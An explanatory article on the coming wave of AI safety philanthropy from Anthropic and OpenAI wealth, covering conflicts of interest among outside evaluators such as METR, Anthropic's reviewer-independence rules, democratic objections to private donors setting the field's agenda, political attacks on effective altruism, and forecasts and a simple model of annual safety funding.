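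Parts of this are accurate. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, and an unnamed nonprofit owns the couple's Anthropic stake. But Facebook money paid for most of Coefficient's past grants, so those grants did not depend on Anthropic's success. Bass's statement that METR is on Anthropic's payroll also conflicts with METR's policy of taking no money from AI companies.

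METR's direct financial incentive looks small even if Bass is right about who owns the stake. Suppose the stake is worth $2 billion and Anthropic's share price rises by half, adding $1 billion. If the nonprofit pays out 5% of that gain each year, half of the payout goes to AI safety and METR gets 1% of that half, METR receives an extra $250,000 a year. On Bass's figure of $7.7 billion for the stake, it receives a little under $1 million extra. Losing a major funder would hurt a group of METR's size much more, which is a reason to worry more about self-censorship than about the share price.

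The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reported that Alexander Berger answered such charges by saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Berger is an interested party, so his denial is weaker evidence than Transformer's conduct. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against its own main funder and disclosed the connection.

Elmore thinks the funder withholds money from people who want to stop AI development, while Bass thinks the same funder pays for exaggerated warnings about AI. Both could be partly right if the funder favours groups that consider AI very dangerous but are willing to work with the companies building it.

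A funder's stake in one lab could also make scrutiny of its competitors harsher. Coefficient had awarded Redwood Research $36.6 million before Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. The Next Web reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. A damning report on OpenAI could help Anthropic and so raise the value of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in it. OpenAI invited the investigators, which suggests it was not very worried about this.

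### Friends and former colleagues

Social ties would remain even if every safety group refused lab-linked money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026) uses this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* to argue that METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. For example, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

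Gyges adds that several prominent METR employees used to hold senior jobs at Coefficient. People also move from the funder to the lab. Before publishing *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith showed the post to both organisations' communications teams as a courtesy, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. But people who expect to work together again have reasons to soften their public criticism of each other.

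An Anthropic employee who holds equity has argued that these pressures matter much more than the shares. The employee estimates that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco has easily ten times as much effect as the shares on how a person thinks about AI. Employees are poor judges of their own biases, but the claim is plausible because a researcher meets friends and colleagues every day and may think about a donor only when a grant is due for renewal.

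Recusal can deal with conflicts of interest from marriages and shared homes, but it is much less practical for friendships, because the field is small and the people who know how to test frontier models mostly learned to do it together. Bringing in reviewers from other professions would reduce the problem, though they would have somewhat less expertise.

### Looking like a lobbying arm

A group that takes industry money can lose credibility even if the money doesn't change what it reports. The EA Forum commenter whom Transformer quoted warned that critics could easily portray groups with industry donors as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". An official who dislikes a group's findings could then dismiss them by pointing to its donors.

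Transformer published that warning in March 2026, and Bass made almost exactly this accusation six months later. That same month, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. Most of the employees' shares were still locked up at the time. METR was already refusing money from labs and their executives, so refusing the money does not prevent the charge.

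Refusing the money does make the charge easier to answer. METR can point to a rule and say that Anthropic does not pay it. A group that had taken $10 million from Anthropic's staff would have to show that the money had not affected its work, which is much harder.

### Who reviews a lab's safety claims

All of these problems matter most for outside reviewers, because they often see evidence that the public cannot. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports but may remove confidential information from them. An outside reviewer receives a nearly complete version and comments on it publicly. Anthropic must arrange a full review when a report covers a model that can greatly accelerate AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at other times.

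The version of the policy that Anthropic released in February 2026 required reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, then pointed out on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to serve as reviewers.

The July version bars some conflicts explicitly and leaves others to judgement:

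| Situation | Explicit rule in the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| The reviewing organisation owns Anthropic shares | Barred |
| A reviewer, or anyone above them in the organisation, owns Anthropic shares | Barred |
| One of these people is related to, dating or living with someone at Anthropic | Barred |
| Reviewers have close friends at Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic employees donate half of the organisation's budget in cash | None |
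| The organisation's main funder owns Anthropic shares | None |

Under the policy's broader test, reviewers should have incentives to be candid, and their revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each choice of reviewer, so it could reject a nonprofit that depended on employees' gifts. But "entirely" is a weak standard, since a reviewer that got 60% of its budget from Anthropic's staff would pass.

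Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter condition: the evaluators now placed inside the company should not hold Anthropic equity or depend on the company financially or operationally. As with the match, it is unclear whether employees' donations count as dependence on the company. Anthropic could settle this by capping how much of a reviewer's budget may come from staff donations and matching shares combined.

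METR is the most important test of this view so far, because in October Anthropic began giving it access similar to an employee's. Gyges finds two financial links between them. First, METR accepts free use of the labs' models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. Second, its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient financed. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admits this can't be proved. Evaluators need access to models, and paying for it would make them more independent only if someone other than the labs covered the cost.

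Anthropic's control over information has limited METR's public work more visibly than any donation has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to say that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and did so. Readers therefore know that they are taking METR's conclusions partly on trust. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, as Gyges notes, so METR has a reason to stay on good terms even if it accepts no money.

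The commercial alternative has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, or 20 times METR's RAND funding. SecureBio, a third evaluator, is linked to a competitor because the OpenAI Foundation funds its separate work on detecting outbreaks.

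Supporters of lab-linked giving can fairly say that the labs' critics would have less money if they refused it. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and Anthropic has 5,300. If a nonprofit turns down money from the labs and their staff, it must rely on the few other donors who care about AI safety, and the largest of those also has a charitable stake in Anthropic. A nonprofit could instead accept employees' donations through a pool that hides the donors' names and commits the money for several years. That would make it harder for any one donor to punish an unwelcome report, though the donors would still choose whether to support the pool again.

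## The view that the public should decide how this wealth is used

Some critics think people who got rich from AI should not set the agenda for managing its risks, even if every donor is sincere and every grantee is unbiased. Hiding donors' names might protect a safety group from its funders, but it would not resolve this objection, because the donors would still choose which problems the field works on.

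Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, argues that the public, not the companies, has to define what AI companies owe society. She raised this objection in June 2026, when Anthropic announced a $150 million programme to place AI coaches in nonprofits. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes her as saying, "The fox can't guard the henhouse." She wants stricter regulation and wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms.

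### Philanthropy as a form of power

Stanford political theorist Rob Reich has developed this argument in more detail. In his July debate with Alexander Berger, he described big philanthropy as private assets directed toward public influence. He thinks this makes it a form of power, which in a democracy deserves scrutiny rather than gratitude. Asterisk, which published the debate, receives funding from Berger's organisation, Coefficient Giving.

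Reich gives the example of Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising, liked it and launched a pilot in American schools. Reich has ideas about education too, but he can't pay to try them on other people's children. Voters can remove a school board that picks a bad curriculum, but they can't remove Gates.

When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation in 1910, politicians and civic leaders feared that so much private power would undermine democracy. Congress refused, and Rockefeller got his charter from New York State instead (McKey 2025, *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*).

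Reich would keep large foundations. He argues in *Just Giving*, summarised by Stanford PACS, that they can serve democracy through "discovery", meaning long experiments that elected officials are reluctant to fund. He says donors should then "audition" the results before the public, which decides whether to adopt them. For example, a donor might pay for several years of work on a test for dangerous AI abilities, and a legislature would then decide whether labs must run it.

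The argument that donors try out ideas for the public to judge is less convincing if donors also pay people who advise lawmakers. By 2023, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded by what is now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of technology fellows in Senate offices. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term AI risks and away from rules that would constrain companies immediately. Anthropic has also funded policy advocacy directly, giving $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on condition that none of it goes towards electing candidates. Reich himself warns that donors come closest to plutocracy when they try to change public policy.

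### Where the public has a legal claim

The public's claim on OpenAI's wealth is unusually strong because OpenAI began as a charity. In December 2024, the company proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of dozens of California nonprofits and other groups, asked the state's attorney general to protect the charity's assets and move them to independent organisations. In an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers instead asked that the nonprofit keep control.

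OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, which gave the letter's signatories much of what they had asked for, at least formally. The coalition got less, because the money stayed with a foundation that has almost the same board as the company.

These groups had leverage because state attorneys general oversee charities. Nobody has similar leverage over Anthropic's founders, whose remaining shares are private property until they donate them. Critics who want a say over those shares need a new law or the founders' consent.

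### Who decides now

Anthropic's board decides whether the Public Benefit Fund grows. Its first vote to add shares could move about $42 billion, roughly 74 times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2025. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would have no part in the decision. Anthropic has said it will report on the Fund's activities, but Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University pointed out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that this transparency is voluntary.

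Donor-advised funds (DAFs) can hide who funds work on public policy. An Anthropic employee could use one to support a think tank that drafts AI rules, and legislators reading the draft would have no public record linking the employee to the think tank. Reich calls DAFs "a scandal", partly because sponsors earn fees on the money they hold and so gain when donors leave it there. Berger considers DAFs a mid-sized problem. They hold about $300 billion, or half of what Americans give in a year, and he thinks the tax rules favour the rich far more than DAFs do.

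Sponsors can also refuse a donor's request. The Institute for Policy Studies' website, which published *The Shameful Hypocrisy of Schwab’s Donor-Advised Fund Affiliate*, has accused commercial sponsors of cutting off the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, when the Justice Department targeted it. A safety group under federal investigation could lose DAF money in the same way, even if its donors wanted to keep giving.

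Taxpayers share the cost of these gifts without choosing any of them. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar at UCLA, describes the tax breaks on donated stock as a double benefit. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* reports that several members of Congress have complained about the lost revenue. An early Anthropic hire who donates stock that cost almost nothing can save about $1.43 in federal tax for each dollar the gift costs them after those savings. Someone who takes the standard deduction can deduct at most $1,000 of cash gifts a year, which saves $120 in the 12% tax bracket.

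If all seven founders gave away 80% of their shares, valued at the offer price, instead of selling them, the Treasury would forgo up to $26.6 billion in capital gains tax. The loss would be smaller if they would otherwise have kept the stock. This tax subsidy is a good argument for making donors disclose their grants and pay out faster, but a weaker one for letting the public direct the whole gift, since donors bear much of the cost themselves.

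AI safety depends on one funder with one outlook, Coefficient, while opera, which taxpayers also subsidise, has no such dependence. Many of the Anthropic staff who may soon join Coefficient as donors share its roots in effective altruism (EA). Private donors often decide which AI safety theories get tested at all, so a donor's mistaken theory can do more damage than in most fields, where public budgets are much larger than private giving.

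### The White House's complaint

The Trump administration and its allies attack the same donors, but they object to effective altruists' values rather than to the power of private wealth. Their attacks intensified in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump's adviser David Sacks described EA-linked groups as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

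A memo that circulated in the White House that month accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser who doesn't work at the White House wrote it. In October, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, revived a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) links such attacks to the movement's interest in animal welfare and in comparing the value of different lives.

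Effective altruists are not representative of Americans. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Few voters would rank shrimp welfare among the most important charitable causes. But *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. On AI safety, the donors are closer to the public than President Trump is, since he has called the idea of AI taking over a hoax.

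The administration also has reasons to dislike Anthropic, which opposes it on regulation and refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. The administration's allies are not asking for public control of the money either. In *Anthropic’s Job Is to Build Better AI*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) rejects the idea that the company should pursue the public good at all. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

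### What could replace private control

| Proposal | Who would decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax AI companies or their owners | The legislature | None of the revenue has to go to AI safety |
| Public research funding | Agencies and their scientific reviewers | A hostile administration could cut it |
| Equity held for citizens | A public fund, or the citizens themselves | The state would own shares in companies it regulates |
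| An independent board for the Public Benefit Fund | Trustees from outside Anthropic | Someone has to choose the trustees |
| Pooled funds | Professional grantmakers | The public still has no vote |

In June Amodei himself suggested that, if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026)). Anthropic's accompanying proposals cover unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that basic income and shared equity appear only in the proposals for the unprecedented level. Unemployment was 4.3% at the time, so the company supports sharing its wealth through the state only in circumstances that were still far off.

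A higher capital gains tax could leave donors with more influence, because they don't pay it on shares they donate. At the current top rate, donating 500 shares leaves the early hire about $18,000 worse off than selling them would. At 35%, the difference falls to about $13,000, so giving becomes more attractive. Congress could avoid this by taxing the gain when someone donates the stock.

DeVaan's proposal for government research would do more for AI safety directly. It could also draw on private money without letting donors choose the projects. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation partnered with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to award $10.9 million for research on safe AI, and scientists could apply to the agency rather than to a wealthy donor's advisers.

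Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed a more ambitious plan with Senator Bernie Sanders, in which the public would own part of the AI companies through a wealth fund. If the fund held stock equal to the Public Benefit Fund's $74 billion and paid out 4% a year, each American would receive about $9 a year at first. The fund would also give the government a reason to protect the labs' share prices, the same conflict of interest that worries critics of safety groups.

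The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that Elon Musk has promised to give every child in America one SpaceX share next year. That would make citizens shareholders, but Musk alone would have decided who received shares and how many.

Appointing independent trustees for the Public Benefit Fund would be a smaller change, and Anthropic could make it without waiting for Congress. The trustees would need a fixed payout and the power to refuse the company's requests. There is little experience with guardians of this kind. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have let guardians of a mission override investors. One arrangement failed, OpenAI's broke down once, and Anthropic's has not yet been seriously tested with the company publicly listed. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue in a Harvard Law paper that OpenAI's restructuring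 did not fix the underlying problem.

Reich's advice to donors is more conventional than his theory. He recommends pooled funds, including Coefficient, because they have the staff to spend large sums well. That would take decisions away from busy engineers, but it would also leave fewer people making them. Priya Shanker, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, suggests giving the people affected some authority. She cites Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million effort to reform schools in Newark, where she thinks donors should have listened first and let residents help set priorities. The people affected are easier to identify for a school district than for advanced AI, which affects almost everyone, so a panel of ordinary citizens chosen by lot might be the nearest equivalent.

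### The case for leaving donors in charge

Private donors took the risks of advanced AI seriously long before governments did. Open Philanthropy was funding work on these risks by 2016. Britain set up the first government institute for testing frontier models in November 2023. If the field had waited for public money, governments would have found far fewer people who knew how to test a model. This is a strong defence of what donors did when officials ignored the problem, but a weaker argument for leaving donors in charge now that governments have begun to act.

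Berger adds that voters and elected officials neglect people who can't vote in their elections. American voters have little reason to fund a malaria vaccine, and a city council has little reason to build homes for people who have not moved there yet. The argument extends to AI, since an accident at an American lab could harm people in other countries and people not yet born. Berger also considers giving a personal freedom that should not need the public's approval. Reich replies that the freedom to give does not entitle anyone to tax subsidies, permanent institutions or light oversight.

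Public control would also mean control by whoever holds office. An administration whose president calls AI takeover a hoax would be a questionable choice to run the field's only source of money, even though it set up a process in June to vet new models for security risks. Private funding protects against such government blind spots, but only if donors differ from one another. One funder is so dominant that AI safety funding has little pluralism, even though it is independent of the government.

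Amodei partly agrees with the democratic objection. He has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies have gained almost by accident (Fortune, 2026). He also warned other billionaires that if they don't support a good tax on AI wealth, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" (Axios, *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, 2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defends both the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, for saving millions of lives, so he does not treat private giving as a substitute for public action.

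In the same essay, he wrote that those leading the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power". The founders' pledge covers only the wealth, since they can give away the pledged stock and still control the general vote.

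## How much will reach safety work, and when

Founders and employees still hold most of the stock they have promised to donate, so any figure for what AI safety will receive is a forecast. A reasonable central guess is $1 billion to $2 billion a year from about 2028, mostly from Anthropic's staff. Expected funding for the whole field in 2026 is about $1.85 billion. Published forecasts range far more widely, partly because they don't all count the same money.

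### What the forecasts count

Many of the figures in circulation trace back to a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff. She estimated that Anthropic's founders and staff, together with the OpenAI Foundation, held about $370 billion meant for charity. Her figure of $37 billion a year assumes a 10% annual payout from that pool, according to TNW.

Alexander Berger's figure of $40 billion a year adds little independent evidence. TNW describes it as essentially Ransohoff's model, repeated by the person whose organisation may benefit most. Berger told the Asterisk audience that both inputs are highly uncertain and that the range of outcomes is much wider than one would infer from a single number.

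Ransohoff's estimate of the pool's size holds up well. The OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion at the end of 2025. At the closing price on 23 November 2026, the founders' pledge was worth $118 billion and the employees' pledges and match were worth $70 billion, for a total of $355 billion. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which came after the essay, adds another $74 billion. The 10% payout is a guess about how donors will behave, and nothing since May has tested it.

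The Financial Times reported on the same donors in the summer of 2026, mostly covering giving that had already happened. According to Gizmodo's summary, *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*, more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees had signed a pledge to give away 10% of their income. Gizmodo also credits Wired with a forecast of $15 billion a year from Anthropic's listing alone. Berger attributes about half of Ransohoff's pool to the OpenAI Foundation, so Ransohoff's method gives about $18 billion a year for Anthropic's donors. That roughly agrees with Wired's forecast, though the two may share inputs.

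The lowest forecasts appeared in the comments on Jeff Kaufman's December 2025 post on giving early. One commenter used made-up inputs, including that donors on Anthropic's staff would give away half of their equity, and got $7.5 billion over 20 years, or about $500 million a year with interest. Another thought that half was ten times too high, recalling that the typical person who takes a well-paid job in order to donate gives only about 5% of their income. This commenter expected $250 million to $1 billion in total, with perhaps $100 million in the first few years.

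| Forecast | Date | Whose money | Amount, for all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of Kaufman's post | December 2025 | Anthropic's staff | $7.5 billion over 20 years |
| Reply to that reader | December 2025 | Anthropic's staff | $250 million to $1 billion in total |
| Ransohoff | May 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and staff | $37 billion a year |
| Wired, cited by Gizmodo | Summer 2026 | Anthropic's donors | $15 billion a year |
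| TechCrunch | 19 November 2026 | Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and match | $156 billion in stock, to spend over many years |

### Why they are so far apart

Valuation explains part of the gap. In his post, Kaufman assumed Anthropic might be worth $300 billion, a fifth of its value at the listing. The forum estimates also leave out the OpenAI Foundation, which is already a charity and makes up half of Ransohoff's total.

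Judging by later figures, the first reader's $7.5 billion in the forum dispute was much closer than the reply, at least as a forecast of pledges. At a $300 billion valuation, one of today's Anthropic shares would be worth about $18. The 242 million shares that TechCrunch estimates employees have pledged would then be worth about $4.4 billion, or nearly $15 billion with the match.

The size of employees' pledges may reflect how much stock they hold more than how generous they are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading. The filing capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked shares. If 316 million is that 10%, the group owns about 3.2 billion shares, and employees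 have pledged less than 8% of them.

Two older predictions about actual gifts can also now be partly checked. In early 2025, a forum user offered an even-odds bet that donations of Anthropic equity, excluding the match, would exceed $400 million within four years. Dario Amodei's gift of 4.6 million shares was alone worth about that much in November 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers*, last updated in February 2026, was too optimistic. It predicted that the founders would transfer $1 billion to $8 billion before the listing, but publicly known transfers fall well short of that.

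The wiki also put employees' commitments to donor-advised funds (DAFs) at $20 billion to $40 billion when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. At that valuation, TechCrunch's estimate of the pledges and match together comes to about $19 billion, so the wiki's range looks high even if it includes the match.

### The sceptics' case

The sceptics doubt that promised money turns into grants at anything like 10% a year. In his debate with Berger, Rob Reich said that even wealthy people gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year in the two earlier waves of American wealth. At that rate, Ransohoff's pool would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich quoted Lyell Sakaue, "philanthropic liquidity is not philanthropic generosity", meaning that people who can now afford to give may still not give.

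His comparison is a little unfair to Ransohoff. The historical rate applies to everything rich people own, whereas her pool contains only what donors have promised and what a charity already holds. If Anthropic's founders gave away 1.5% of all their shares each year, charities would receive about $2.2 billion, compared with $11.8 billion if they gave away 10% of their pledged shares. The gap is still more than fivefold, but smaller than the rates alone suggest.

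The founders' pledge is also revocable and has no timetable. Transformer raised the possibility that employees would spend their money on superyachts instead of malaria nets. The sceptical reader of Kaufman's post added that senior people hold most of the stock and are probably more selfish than average. Someone else replied that the opposite is more likely at Anthropic, because its leaders and early staff have closer ties to effective altruism than recent hires do, and because each extra dollar improves a rich person's life less.

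Delay is a more serious problem than donors changing their minds. Frontier-lab employees who work long hours have little time to study charities, and one participant in the same discussion worried that many would put off their decisions until AI had transformed the world. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step".

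DAFs make it easy to wait because they have no payout rule, so how quickly the money is granted depends heavily on the rate donors choose. If the investments do not grow, a donor who grants 5% of the balance each year still has more than half of the original balance after 13 years. At 10%, more than half remains after six years. At 24%, about the average for DAFs, more than half is gone within three years. Reich urged donors who use these accounts to commit to a rate of 10% or 20%.

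Berger also points out that the OpenAI Foundation could legally meet its $1 billion target by moving money into a donor-advised fund, but he doubts that it will. He suspects that the Foundation will eventually become a private foundation. The 5% payout rule would then require it to pay out about $8.4 billion a year, which could add more to annual giving than any decision by Anthropic's staff.

There is also reason to think these donors will give faster than earlier ones. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, agrees with the sceptics that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he told Pollard that the sense of danger and promise around AI should make its donors give more urgently. If donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade or two act on that belief, as Reich urges, even Ransohoff's estimate could be far too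 low. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, says that AI workers are already giving, though he has a commercial interest because Daffy sells the accounts they give through.

The sceptics are more convincing about how quickly the money will arrive than about how much will eventually arrive. Employees who break a pledge lose a match of up to three shares for each one they give, but they lose nothing if they take ten years to make grants.

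### Which causes the donors have in mind

Safety is one of many causes the donors could fund, and their few public statements mostly concern other things. Dario Amodei presented the founders' pledge as a response to inequality. The next gift from a founder will probably go to Trump Accounts, the government savings programme for children. Michael Dell, founder of the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan have committed $6.25 billion to them, more than ten times what AI safety received from all donors in 2025.

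Global health is AI safety's strongest competitor for money from donors who follow effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, has committed $1 billion to GiveWell, as much as it expects to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. In its announcement, quoted by Pollard, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", so it is planning for other donors to put a good deal of the new money into health.

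Health charities are competing for this money. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influenced many of these donors, called the moment a once-in-a-lifetime chance to act on extreme poverty. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment to supply many more phones at about $15 each. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series of proposals from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, includes a much larger vaccination effort and better care for mothers and newborns.

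Animal charities expect money too. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that philanthropies are already talking to AI employees, and that causes most donors overlook could do unusually well. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, though he has been in touch with only a couple of Anthropic employees.

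Anthropic's own giving goes mainly to workers and communities. It set up the Public Benefit Fund and in November pledged $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits. Canelakes lists a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme among the first recipients.

Past spending gives three very different benchmarks for safety's share:

- AI safety's $566 million in 2025 was equal to about 0.1% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to all causes.
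- The OpenAI Foundation probably put 3% to 10% of its 2026 grants into safety, if the total for model safety was between $30 million and $100 million.
- Coefficient Giving spent up to half of its 2025 budget on AI safety.

Anthropic's early employees probably give more like Coefficient than like the public, and they control most of the pledged stock once the match is included. But many effective altruists prefer to fund health or animal welfare, and later hires have weaker ties to the movement. It is plausible that employees as a group will direct about 20% of their giving to safety work, though no survey or list of grants confirms this.

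Berger expects "historically large increases" in giving to AI safety and to projects that use AI for good. Combining the two makes the prediction less useful, because funding for an AI drug discovery tool would count towards it.

### When the shares come free

Anthropic's lockup releases shares in stages, which the filings count from the prospectus of 18 November 2026:

| Date | What holders can do |
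|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Staff, former staff and others in their group could begin selling up to 316 million shares |
| 15 December 2026 | A first batch of other restricted shares may come free |
| 5 January, 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Further batches may come free |
| Spring 2027, by 17 May at the latest | The lockup ends for most holders |
| Around 17 May 2027 | The founders can sell or give part of their stock |
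| By 18 November 2027 | The founders' lockup ends |

The dates up to 2 February come from an amendment that Anthropic filed on 10 November, and EconoTimes reports that caps and other conditions apply to each release. According to Canelakes, the general lockup may end early once Anthropic has reported its results for the first quarter of 2027, and the founders' lockup may end early after the third-quarter results.

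Some staff could have donated shares in November, but most of the pledged stock can't be donated until spring. The winter releases may matter more for early investors like Jaan Tallinn who already have regular grantees. A safety group can't count on this money to pay salaries in January.

Even after the shares can be sold, a gift takes time to reach a safety group, because the receiving charity has to sell them and someone has to choose and assess a grant. An employee who acted quickly in May could have money with a safety group by late summer. Late 2027 or 2028 is more realistic for most employees, and 2028 or later for the founders. Employees have a tax reason to donate the shares during 2027, but not to make the grants that year.

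Anthropic has not said when the Public Benefit Fund will start to distribute money. In October, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) reported that the fund still needed shareholders' approval, which Anthropic planned to seek after the listing. The company has promised more detail on governance in the coming months.

### A simple model

The annual amount depends on the pool of promised wealth, the share of it that goes to AI safety, and the fraction that donors pay out each year.

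Take the employees' pledges and the match first, because they have the clearest route to safety groups. Assume a pool of $70 billion, which requires that TechCrunch's estimate is right, that every employee keeps their pledge and that the share price stays at its 23 November close. Assume that 20% goes to safety, which is a guess. Assume a payout of 10% a year, which is Ransohoff's guess. Then

$70 billion × 20% × 10% = $1.4 billion a year.

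That is two and a half times what the field received in 2025 and about three quarters of the total expected for 2026. The result changes in proportion to each input:

| Assumption changed | Safety money a year | Compared with expected 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.4 billion | 76% |
| Half the stock never reaches charity | $700 million | 38% |
| 5% goes to safety | $350 million | 19% |
| 50% goes to safety, as at Coefficient | $3.5 billion | 189% |
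| Donors pay out 5% a year | $700 million | 38% |
| Donors pay out 24% a year, the DAF average | $3.4 billion | 182% |
| All three low: half the stock, 5% to safety, 5% paid out | $88 million | 5% |
| Both high: 50% to safety, 24% paid out | $8.4 billion | 454% |

The two bottom rows differ almost a hundredfold, although no single assumption in them is absurd. Each row is unlikely because its assumptions would all have to turn out high or all turn out low. New evidence about the share that goes to safety would be the most valuable, since benchmarks for it range from 0.1% to about half.

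The other large holders add less to the total than you might expect from their wealth. The shares of giving that go to safety and the founders' payout rate below are assumptions. The OpenAI Foundation's payout rate is based on its 2026 target of $1 billion.

| Holder | Pool | To safety | Paid out each year | Safety money a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and match | $70 billion | 20% | 10% | $1.4 billion |
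| Anthropic's founders | $118 billion | 10% | 5% | $590 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | 5% | 0.6% | $50 million |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | 0% | Not announced | None |
| Total | $429 billion | | | About $2 billion |

The employees own the smallest pool but supply two thirds of the money. If the founders gave nothing to safety for several years, about $1.45 billion would remain. If a quarter of the employees' stock also failed to reach charity, the total would fall to about $1.1 billion. If the OpenAI Foundation had to pay out 5% of its assets, its safety funding would rise from $50 million to about $420 million, even with the same small share going to safety.

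These figures are for a full year of giving, but 2027 will be only a partial year. If every employee transferred their pledged shares in mid-May and began making grants immediately, safety groups would receive about $900 million by the end of December. They will more likely receive half of that or less, because people take time to decide where to give.

The annual amount would then fall as donors spent down the pool, unless the share price rose. If the employees paid out 10% of the remaining pool each year, they would give safety groups $1.4 billion in the first full year and about $920 million in the fifth, or $5.7 billion over the five years. A charity that hired permanent staff based on the first year's grants would need other income by the fifth.

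Existing donors may also cut back in response to the new money. Berger describes Coefficient's faster spending partly as a bridge until much more funding arrives, so Coefficient could reasonably slow down then. If Coefficient halved its expected $1 billion for AI safety, a $1.4 billion inflow from Anthropic's employees would increase the field's funding by only $900 million a year.

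## What earlier technology fortunes did for the causes they chose

Forecasts of AI safety funding depend on guesses about how donors will behave, and earlier fortunes are the best available check on those guesses. Most very rich people who promise to give away half their wealth give slowly, and many die before they finish. But a few who concentrated on one cause built much of the field that now works on it.

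### Whether billionaires keep their pledges

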